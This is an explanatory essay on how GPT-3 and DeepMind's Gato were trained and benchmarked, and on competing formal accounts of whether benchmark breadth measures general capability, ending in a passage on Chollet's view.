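# Language Models, Multi-Modal Agents and What Benchmark Breadth Shows About Capability

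## How GPT-3 and Gato work and how each was tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A multi-modal agent takes in several kinds of data, such as camera images, text and readings from a robot's joints, and produces actions as well as words. Developers of both have tended to present their systems in terms of breadth, which is the number and variety of tasks on which a system scores above some level. They measure breadth with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items or simulated environments with a scoring rule. Many people take breadth as a sign of a general capability that would carry over to untested tasks. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "general".

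Two older systems make the disagreement easier to see. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, did many text tasks given only a written prompt. Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, used a single network to play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, among what DeepMind counted as 604 tasks. Both became known for their generality, but for quite different reasons. Newer systems overtook both long ago, so the scores below are out of date, but the two ways of testing are still in use, as are the two ideas of what it means to "do" a task.

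### Next-token prediction

GPT-3 and Gato are trained with the same procedure. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a GPT-3 token covers about 0.7 of a word on average), and gives each distinct token a number. The network takes a sequence of these numbers and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Norway is", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "Oslo" and spreads the rest over continuations like "a" or "located".

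The probability of a whole passage is the product of these guesses, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln P(\text{passage})=\ln q_1+\ln q_2+\dots+\ln q_n$$

Here $n$ is the length of the passage in tokens, and $q_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the token at position $i$, given the tokens before it. These probabilities depend on the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the parameters to increase this sum over the training text. Engineers usually express this as minimising a loss, which at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at every position.

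To produce text, software picks a token using the predicted probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. GPT-3 and Gato both use a transformer, a design in which the computation at each position can use all earlier positions up to a fixed maximum, the context window. Tokens outside the window don't affect the prediction.

A text predictor can do many tasks because many tasks can be written as a passage with its end missing. A translation exercise is an English sentence followed by a French one, and a quiz is a list of questions with their answers. If the network predicts the missing end well, it has done the task, regardless of how it produced the prediction.

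### GPT-3 and the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) mainly scaled up this idea. They kept nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, but raised the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. To isolate the effect of size, they trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The text came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, plus books, Wikipedia and a more selective collection of web pages. The team sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

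Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it, which meant changing its weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Fine-tuned models scored well, but every new task needed its own dataset. Brown and colleagues also worried that such scores overstate a model's ability, because a large network trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns in them and then do worse on data from other sources.

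Their alternative was in-context learning, which puts the task in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. They tested it in three settings, where a "shot" is a worked example:

- Zero-shot: the prompt holds an instruction in plain language and no examples.
- One-shot: the prompt adds a single worked example.
- Few-shot: the prompt holds as many worked examples as fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100, and then the item in question.

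In few-shot translation, the prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and ends with an English sentence for the model to translate. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) have adopted the terms "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot".

"Learning" is a slightly awkward word for this, since the network's weights don't change. Brown and colleagues said they could not tell how far GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples and how far the examples only helped it recognise a task from its training text. They expected this to vary by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, while puzzles with invented rules looked more like new tasks.

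On multiple-choice items, the team took the option GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer, usually after correcting for length. On open questions, GPT-3 generated an answer and software compared it with a reference answer. Where a benchmark had a separate development set, the team tried different numbers of prompt examples on it and used the number that scored best for the test.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do in 2020

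The team sorted its tests into nine groups: sentence and story completion, factual questions answered from memory, translation, ambiguous pronouns, common-sense and science questions, reading comprehension, the standard SuperGLUE collection of language tests, logical relations between sentences, and small puzzles the team made up. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent on six of the benchmarks, next to the best earlier result the team listed for each.

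| Benchmark | What an item asks for | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | The answer to a trivia question | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | The answer to a factual question | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winogrande | What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
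| ARC (Challenge) | A choice of answer in a school science exam | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE-h | A choice of answer in a high-school English exam | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

TriviaQA is one of GPT-3's best results. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters had reached 50.1%, or 60.5% with extra training aimed at question answering, and GPT-3 beat both figures without any examples in the prompt. With examples, it also scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned system that could search an index of 21 million documents, although GPT-3 could use only what its weights had retained. GPT-3 did much worse on Natural Questions, which looks like the same kind of test to a layman. Brown and colleagues suggested that its questions depend on very fine-grained detail from Wikipedia, which may have exceeded what GPT-3 could store. The two results conflict if "answering factual questions" is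 counted as one task.

GPT-3's arithmetic tests used 2,000 random problems of each of ten types, written in words, and counted only exact answers as correct. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it got 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions right. Accuracy on both fell to about 25% with four digits and 9 or 10% with five. On two-digit multiplication, it scored 29.2%. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time and scored under 10% on everything else, so most of this ability appeared in the last step up in size.

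Memorisation does not explain GPT-3's results on three-digit arithmetic. The team searched the training text for its three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a one, which suggests the model was calculating rather than recalling answers. Still, the decline with length is odd if addition is a single skill, since a person who can add three-digit numbers can also add five-digit ones, just more slowly. Whatever GPT-3 was doing worked on short numbers and mostly failed on long ones. Whoever lists the tasks decides whether that counts as one task passed, or as two passed and two failed.

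GPT-3 did no better than chance on WiC ("Word in Context"), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, and it still did poorly when the team tried other phrasings of the prompt. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test, in three rounds, of whether one sentence follows from another. Every smaller version of the model scored at chance on it. The full model improved on chance only in the hardest round, where it got part of the way to the best earlier result. Brown and colleagues noticed that these tests all involve comparing two pieces of text. They guessed that a network that processes text in only one direction is badly suited to going back and comparing, but they did not test this.

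WiC is one of the eight tests in SuperGLUE. GPT-3's few-shot average across the eight was 71.8, slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an earlier language model, and well below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. The average alone doesn't show that GPT-3 scored at chance on WiC.

The invented puzzles best show what the examples in the prompt contribute. In one, the team inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with many. Such strings are probably rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues took the rise as a sign that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt. That seems a fair reading, though some of the gain may come from the examples making the task clearer. When the puzzle was to restore a word spelled backwards, accuracy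 stayed below 1% in every setting.

Some test items may also have been in GPT-3's training text, a problem researchers call contamination. The team had meant to remove overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they also scored GPT-3 on a "clean" version of each benchmark, which left out any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. Most scores hardly changed. Scores dropped by about three points on two benchmarks, Winograd (the predecessor of Winogrande) and PIQA, a test of everyday physics, and the team marked those results with an asterisk. The team left out the results for a handful of other benchmarks because they were almost entirely contained in the training text.

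The paper summarised its results in a chart of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, in which few-shot accuracy rises faster than zero-shot accuracy as models grow. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, reprinted a version of the chart and added that GPT-2 had shown little of this behaviour. Brown and colleagues warned readers against treating the average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark. The chart is fairly good evidence that larger models made better use of their prompts. It is much weaker evidence of how general GPT-3 was, because the 42 benchmarks were just the ones the team chose to run.

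### How Gato turns everything into tokens

Gato took the same recipe outside text. As DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes it, the same network with the same weights handles every task, and context determines whether the output is text, a button press or a set of joint torques (the turning forces that a robot's motors apply). For that to work, all the data have to end up in one flat sequence, and each kind gets there by its own route:

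- Text goes through a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images break up into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turns each square directly into a vector, the form in which the transformer takes all its input, so image squares have no vocabulary numbers.
- Button presses and other choices from a fixed menu become whole numbers between 0 and 1,023.
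- Joint torques and other continuous quantities first go onto a scale from −1 to 1, if they are not on it already. The software divides that scale into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the number of the bin. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

Some of the same numbers encode both text and button presses, so a token might be a piece of a word in one sequence and a joystick move in another. Only the surrounding tokens distinguish the two. For tasks that involve acting, the sequence goes through the moments in chronological order, listing the observations, a separator and the action taken for each.

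Most of the sequences came from specialist AI agents, each of which had learned one task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). DeepMind recorded what these agents observed and did, then trained Gato to reproduce their actions. This method is called behaviour cloning, and Gato itself received no reward. Because the recordings included clumsy early attempts, DeepMind kept only episodes (complete runs through a task) whose total reward was at least 80% of what the specialist could sustain. The rest of the training data was ordinary text and captioned pictures.

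The loss is the one from next-token prediction with a mask added:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{b,\,i} m_{b,i}\,\ln q_{b,i}$$

The sum runs over every position $i$ in every sequence $b$ of a batch, which is the set of sequences the network trains on in one step. As before, $q_{b,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to the actual token at that position. The mask $m_{b,i}$ is 1 when that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 when it is an observation. In a game, the loss therefore trains Gato to predict the specialist's actions but not the next frame. If $m$ is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to the loss for a plain text predictor like GPT-3.

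Many environments look alike, and Gato's weights don't indicate which one it is in, so DeepMind used prompts to identify the task. A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode by the same specialist on the same task. At test time, the sequence began with part of a successful demonstration. The environment then supplies its first observation, Gato generates the tokens of an action one at a time, the software decodes them and carries out the action, and the environment returns a new observation. This repeats, with Gato using all earlier observations and actions that fit in its context window of 1,024 tokens.

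That window is short. If each moment of a game takes 16 image squares, a separator and one action, or 18 tokens in all, the window holds 56 moments, which is a few seconds of play at the speed of most video games. Gato could use the demonstration at the front to identify which of its known tasks it faced, but the researchers judged the window too small to teach it a new task the way GPT-3's examples did. For new tasks they used fine-tuning instead, which they tested on four tasks held out of training.

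Gato was small even for 2022, with 1.18 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as GPT-3. DeepMind kept it small so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot arm. DeepMind also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters, and the larger models consistently did better for the same amount of training data.

### What Gato scored in 2022

Scores in different games are not comparable as they stand, so DeepMind converted them into expert-normalised scores:

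$$\text{score}=100\%\times\frac{\text{Gato's result}-\text{random play}}{\text{specialist's result}-\text{random play}}$$

If random play earns 20 points in some game and the specialist earns 300, then 160 points count as 50%. The specialist is the agent whose behaviour Gato copied, so 100% means Gato matched the specialist's score, which may be far above or far below what a person can achieve. DeepMind ran Gato 50 times in each environment and averaged the scores.

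Gato scored above 50% on over 450 of the 604 tasks, most of which were video games and simulated control problems. This figure, about three in four, is the one people usually quote, but it depends a good deal on the threshold. On Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, Gato scored above 50% on 44 of the 45 tasks it had trained on, above 80% on 35, and above 90% on only 3.

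Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of 51 Atari games and more than doubled it on 11. DeepMind then trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44. In the other seven games, the specialist agents that supplied the training data had also scored below the human average, so the network had no good play to copy. The gap suggests that, at this size, learning its other tasks as well made Gato much worse at Atari. DeepMind's researchers thought a larger network might close the gap, which is plausible given their results on size, but they did not build one.

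The robot results were better. In the standard test, a real arm has to stack one object on another, using five sets of object shapes that were absent from the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for a published system built only for this task. A difference of about one point over 200 attempts per set is too small to mean much, so Gato did about as well as the single-purpose system, even though the same network also played Atari and wrote captions. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest, and the single-purpose system showed a similar spread.

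Language was Gato's weak point. The researchers called its dialogue and captioning "rudimentary" and its replies in conversation often "superficial or factually incorrect". They gave no benchmark scores for either task, only samples of hand-picked dialogues and of captions that were not hand-picked. Gato gave one picture three different captions: a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in the middle of a road, and a truck with a kite painted on the back. Claims that Gato could hold a conversation therefore rest on a different and much weaker kind of evidence than claims that it could play games.

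### Two different things to count

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Gato (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images, button presses, joint readings and other sensor values |
| Output | Text | Text, button presses, joint torques |
| Source of training data | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | Recordings of specialist agents, plus text and captioned images |
| How a new task is given | An instruction or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights | Fine-tuning on demonstrations; the prompt only identifies tasks already in training |
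| What counts as a task | A set of text items with right answers | An environment with its own reward |

GPT-3 was tested on 42 benchmarks without being trained specifically for them, which is evidence of generality, but all of them were text. Gato handled a wide range of inputs and outputs, but it had trained on recordings of almost all of the 604 tasks in its headline count. The two counts therefore can't be compared directly, and neither Gato's higher count nor its lower dependence on text settles which system is more general.

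Researchers in each line of work soon adopted features of the other. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that pure text prediction was likely to hit limits, and suggested adding images and treating useful systems as taking goal-directed actions. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and developers began to connect language models to tools. The model writes a search query, a piece of code or a mouse click, software carries it out, and the result comes back as further input. This is the same loop of observation and action that Gato used, with a computer in place of the game. In robotics, Google DeepMind built RT-2, also in 2023, by taking models trained on web text and pictures and training them further on robot recordings in which each movement was written out as tokens. Researchers call such a system a vision-language-action model, and many later robot systems are also built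 on a language model. A current system can therefore take its task from a prompt, as GPT-3 did, and also act on what a camera or a screen shows, as Gato did.

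## The view that breadth is general capability

One way to read GPT-3's 42 benchmarks and Gato's 604 tasks is that being general means doing well on many tasks. On this view, a system with high scores across a wide enough range of tasks is general, just as a runner with good times over many distances is an all-rounder, and there is no further ingredient to look for inside it. This makes generality measurable, but someone has to decide what range is wide enough, which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

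### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid the choice by including every task that a computer could set. They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and settled on a common core: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and picks actions. An environment is whatever produces the observations and rewards, so a game of chess, a maze and a series of bets on coin tosses each count as one. Their formula adds up an agent's results in all of them:

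$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The agent is not told in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn from the rewards it receives which actions increase them.

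The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of each environment $\mu$. The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

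The weights must be unequal because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity, which it does on average if simple environments carry more weight.

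*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is open to doubt because the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and one can follow it without agreeing that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one.

Still, the measure ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher, because it picks up simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so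 Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a test. An average over a benchmark suite has the same form, with a short list of tasks in place of $E$ and usually with equal weights.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered, because a program can translate between any two reference machines, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. But $K$ is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a shift of 10 bits multiplies or divides that weight by 1,024, and the shift can differ from one environment to the next.

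Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage this can do. In one possible environment, the right first action brings a reward of 1 forever, and any other brings 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight and all the others share the rest, every computable environment still has some weight, as the definition requires. Yet any agent that happens to open with the right action scores above 0.999, and any agent that doesn't scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

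Leike and Hutter's general results are just as bad for the measure. For any computable rule of behaviour, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which that rule scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. On some machines, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main constructions unnatural, and a defender can reply that nobody would choose them. But nobody has a criterion for a natural machine. One attempt to derive one from how easily machines can simulate one another failed because the calculation does not converge. Requiring a short translation to and from some trusted machine only moves the choice to the trusted machine. The worst cases are therefore remote, but two real systems could still rank differently under two reasonable machines, and the theory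 puts no useful limit on how often this happens.

### Generality without a hidden intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, leave the weights open. They write $f_M(t)$ for the score of model $M$ on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Q$ for a probability distribution over tasks, which fixes how often each task comes up. Generality is then the expected score:

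$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Legg and Hutter's measure is in effect the special case in which the tasks are computable environments and $Q$ is proportional to $2^{-K}$.

Dhar and colleagues separate this from two assumptions that often come with it. What they call stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks will go on representing ability. Realism is the belief that scores come from a hidden ("latent") property of the model, $I(M)$, which each task converts into a score through a function $g_t$:

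$$E_R(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[g_t(I(M))]$$

To show that someone can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for the average over all three sports and gets a robot that can play them all. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single representation fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The story does show this, but the third engineer's failure carries less weight because Dhar and colleagues stipulate it.

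Dhar and colleagues' better argument against a latent intelligence is that positing one explains nothing extra. Psychologists and neuroscientists have never agreed on what intelligence is, and their confusion has carried over into AI research. Scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together, which proponents of a latent intelligence take as evidence for it. Dhar and colleagues answer that tasks overlap in what they demand, so a system that learns something useful for one will improve on others too, without a single capacity behind them all. They also report that scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, were a poor guide to which models people preferred. They accept that intelligence may exist but see no benefit in using the concept in evaluation.

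If a latent property produces the scores, then $f_M(t)=g_t(I(M))$ for every task, and the two formulas, $E_G$ and $E_R$, give the same number. They differ on untested tasks. Someone who believes in a latent property can estimate it from a few tasks and predict the rest, while someone who has only the average can make predictions only for new tasks that come from the same $Q$.

A result from Leike and Hutter further challenges the idea that only an agent's scores matter. In their version of the measure, rewards count for less the later they come, so almost the whole score depends on the first $k$ steps, for some large $k$. A program could therefore store what AIXI would do after every possible history of up to $k$ steps, act arbitrarily from then on, and still score almost as well as AIXI. A similar machine, which philosophers call Blockhead after Ned Block, holds a conversation by looking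 up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Many people would not call Blockhead intelligent, however well it talks. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, a psychology paper, draws on the same objection to ask whether seeing an agent's program changes how well people expect it to do on other tasks.

The natural reply is that nobody could build such a table. If an environment can return ten observations at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about $10^{100}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any system that does well on so many tasks must therefore use a more compact method than looking up answers. This is a good reply, but it changes the view by treating breadth as evidence of how the system works rather than as all there is to generality. It also fails for small tests, since a table of answers to a few thousand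 published questions is easy to build.

### Success against difficulty

A mean says nothing about which tasks a system fails. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore sort tasks by difficulty before they average anything. The difficulty $h$ may come from the task itself, such as the number of things to remember, or from how many others fail it. For each agent $j$ they plot $\psi_j(h)$, the average success at difficulty $h$, and take three quantities from the curve:

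$$\Psi_j=\int_0^\infty \psi_j(h)\,dh \qquad M_j=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi_j(h)\,dh \qquad S_j=\sqrt{2M_j-\Psi_j^2}$$

$\Psi_j$, the area under the curve, is the agent's capability. $M_j$ is an intermediate quantity that gives more weight to success on hard tasks. $S_j$ is the spread, and generality is $1/S_j$. If an agent solves every task up to difficulty $c$ and none beyond it, then $\Psi_j=c$ and $M_j=c^2/2$, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. This holds even when $c$ is low, so on this account a system can be fully general without being very capable.

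Suppose tasks are spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to difficulty 6 and none above it. System B solves 60% of tasks at every level.

| | Mean score | Capability $\Psi$ | $M$ | Spread $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| System B | 60% | 6 | 30 | 4.9 |

A and B have the same mean and the same capability, but a user can trust A with anything easier than 6, while B fails even the simplest jobs four times in ten. B may also be failing every item in some subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of this with two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The more general agent scores zero on two whole tasks, but it is reliable on easy items and falls off on hard ones. The other gets at least something right in every task, so it seems more general, but sorting its answers by difficulty and subject shows that it misses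 every item in one of four subjects.

The team found real cases of this when it compared 48 people with 12 programs on a test that asks for the missing or next letter in a series. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fit their pattern and missed simple ones that did not.

GPT-3's steep decline on longer additions is also less puzzling when accuracy is plotted as a curve, with the number of digits as the measure of difficulty. Addition can then be treated as a fairly general ability that fails somewhere between three and four digits, without deciding how many separate tasks it contains.

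Measuring generality this way requires choosing a measure of difficulty, and the choice can change which system ranks as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. When they measured a flower's difficulty by how many of its nearest neighbours belong to another species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they used the number of yes-or-no questions needed to classify the flower, it was a support vector machine, a quite different kind of classifier. They also say that their measure does not replace the idea of a broad mental capacity, so it only partly supports the view that no underlying capacity explains the scores.

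Dhar and colleagues adopt the curve and argue that an evaluation must depend on its shape, because two systems with the same mean can fail in different places. That is right, but it fits badly with their own definition of generality as a mean. They also present their formula for spread as following from the 2021 formula, but the two differ. Theirs measures how far a system's successes scatter around their average difficulty. By that formula, System A has a spread of 4.2, while a specialist that solves only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 has a spread of 0.3 and counts as far more general. The 2021 formula gives 0 for System A and 4.2 for the specialist, which surely ranks them correctly.

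### Everything turns on Q

These formulas leave open which tasks belong in $Q$ and how much each should count. If a text system scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0 on robot tasks, and an all-purpose agent scores 0.5 on both, the text system is more general when written tasks make up more than about 56% of $Q$, and the agent is more general when they make up less. GPT-3 and Gato differ in roughly this way, and no fact about either network determines what that percentage should be.

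The weights don't affect the comparison when one system does at least as well as another on every task, because its average is then at least as high under any $Q$. This is probably why people call a new model more general than its predecessor when it improves almost everywhere. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can have such an advantage across all computable environments. Any two agents that behave differently will at some point choose different actions after the same history. There is always an environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first agent's choice and 0 forever after the second's. So the comparison works only within a limited set of tasks, which someone again has to choose.

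Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem to show that testing on many tasks gives a better estimate of future performance. For $n$ tasks with $m$ items each, they first derive an error with two parts, which shrink as $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. They then replace the sum with a single term, $1/\sqrt{nm}$, which does not follow. With 100 tasks of 100 items each, the sum is about 0.2 and the single term is 0.01, so the claimed gain is much too large. The two-part error still supports the weaker but useful conclusion that adding more items to each task cannot make up for having too few tasks.

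Even the weaker conclusion assumes that the tested tasks are independent random draws from the same $Q$ as the tasks the system will face later. Real benchmark suites are not sampled this way. Brown and colleagues used tests that already existed or that they had created themselves, and 254 of Gato's 604 tasks are levels of one simulated 3D world, DeepMind Lab. A plain count of tasks gives that world about two-fifths of the weight. If its levels have a lot in common, they also provide much less evidence about a new kind of task than 254 independent draws would.

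The most defensible form of the view is probably one in which the purpose determines $Q$. An accountant's office and a warehouse each have their own mix of jobs, and the expected score on that mix is a meaningful number. But then a system is general for an office or for a warehouse, and no single scale measures how general it is overall.

### From Gato to claims of AGI

Several researchers have used breadth to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind, is close or already here.

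When Gato came out in May 2022, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over". The Decoder, an AI news site, collected the reactions in *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?* Gato's average performance had risen with each of its three sizes, which supported de Freitas's view, but that is a short trend to extend to human level. He also still saw a need for better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data", as well as bigger models. His colleague Murray Shanahan answered that scaling might be enough, but that he saw little evidence in Gato that it would lead to human-level generalisation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the approach, objected that such systems mix brilliance with mistakes that would make him take his own child to a neurologist. On the difficulty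 curve, those mistakes are failures on easy tasks, which an average score doesn't show.

Others were unimpressed because Gato was generally no better than specialised systems. The essayist Gwern replied that this had also been true of the early GPT models. GPT-1 led the field on almost no tasks without fine-tuning, and GPT-2 often trailed specialised systems, but GPT models kept improving as they got larger. Gwern thought the question was whether Gato would scale in the same way. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a small prototype for being small. It is weaker as evidence for Gato, because people remember GPT for having succeeded, and many other systems that trailed specialised ones never caught up. The comparison also doesn't show whether training on some of Gato's tasks improved its performance on others, and its Atari results give some reason to doubt that it did.

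*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, made a similar case for an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete AGI. Much of their argument rests on the range of those problems and on how little help GPT-4 needed with them. But the team chose the problems itself and judged many answers informally, so the results are closer to a collection of striking examples than to a sample from any $Q$. Dhar and colleagues also list *Sparks* among the works that treat intelligence as a property a model has. If they are right, Bubeck's team took breadth as a sign of general intelligence, and the paper gives little support to the view that general capability is just breadth.

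Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig come closer to that view in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argue that the language models of the time were already general in the ways that matter most, because one model could handle many topics, tasks and languages, and several kinds of input, and could take new instructions from its users. In their view, the models' flaws did not disqualify them, just as the first general-purpose computers were general despite being slow and unreliable. This claim is more precise and easier to accept if generality is separated from capability, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do, because a system can cover a wide range of tasks and still fail when they get hard. The distinction also exposes a weakness in the essay, which sets no minimum difficulty that a system has to handle, so Gato would also qualify if the bar were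 low enough.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set out three levels of evidence for general intelligence. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their argument, they look for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they count this as general intelligence because they do not require a system to exceed human abilities. The comment opens with a March 2025 Turing test in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.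 Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, quotes its conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

The weak step is the comparison with how people judge one another. We can infer a lot about a person from an olympiad medal because someone who can solve very hard problems can nearly always solve easier ones. The letter-series programs show that this need not hold for machines. For a language model, success on the expert tier supports a claim of generality only if someone also checks the easy tasks across many subjects. "The next Turing tests", a *Science* article that Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI summarises in *Beyond the Turing test*, raises a related objection. It argues against treating progress in AI as a single ladder towards human level, and for asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.

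## The view that breadth only records what a system was trained on

Some researchers read a long list of high benchmark scores as a record of a system's training, and as weak evidence about everything else. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's wider ability partly because nobody can train a child on a million olympiad problems and nothing else. Developers can do something like that with a machine, and a machine that learned its skills one at a time could have many of them and still be useless at anything it wasn't trained on.

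A machine for which this is strictly true is easy to describe. Take $n$ specialist programs, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$, each trained on one task, and add a selector $s$ that works out from the incoming data $x$ which task they belong to. The combined machine acts by

$$\pi(x)=\pi_{s(x)}(x)$$

If the selector never errs, the machine scores the same as the specialists, which is 100% on every task on an expert-normalised scale like Gato's. Engineers can keep adding tasks by training a specialist for each one and extending the selector, but the machine never gets better at a task that has no specialist yet. Nobody could use scores on the $n$ tasks to distinguish this machine from one that had found a single method for all of them. The selector machine is also much more realistic than Blockhead, which needs an impossibly large table, since DeepMind already had specialist agents when it trained Gato.

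### Skill that comes from data

Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, makes the most careful case for this reading in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He starts with chess. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess demands of people, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many expected that a champion program would need the same abilities. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves, and its methods carried over to little except similar board games. A program can therefore play chess well without having general abilities. In a person, chess skill is still evidence of general ability, because no one is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used a general capacity to learn it.

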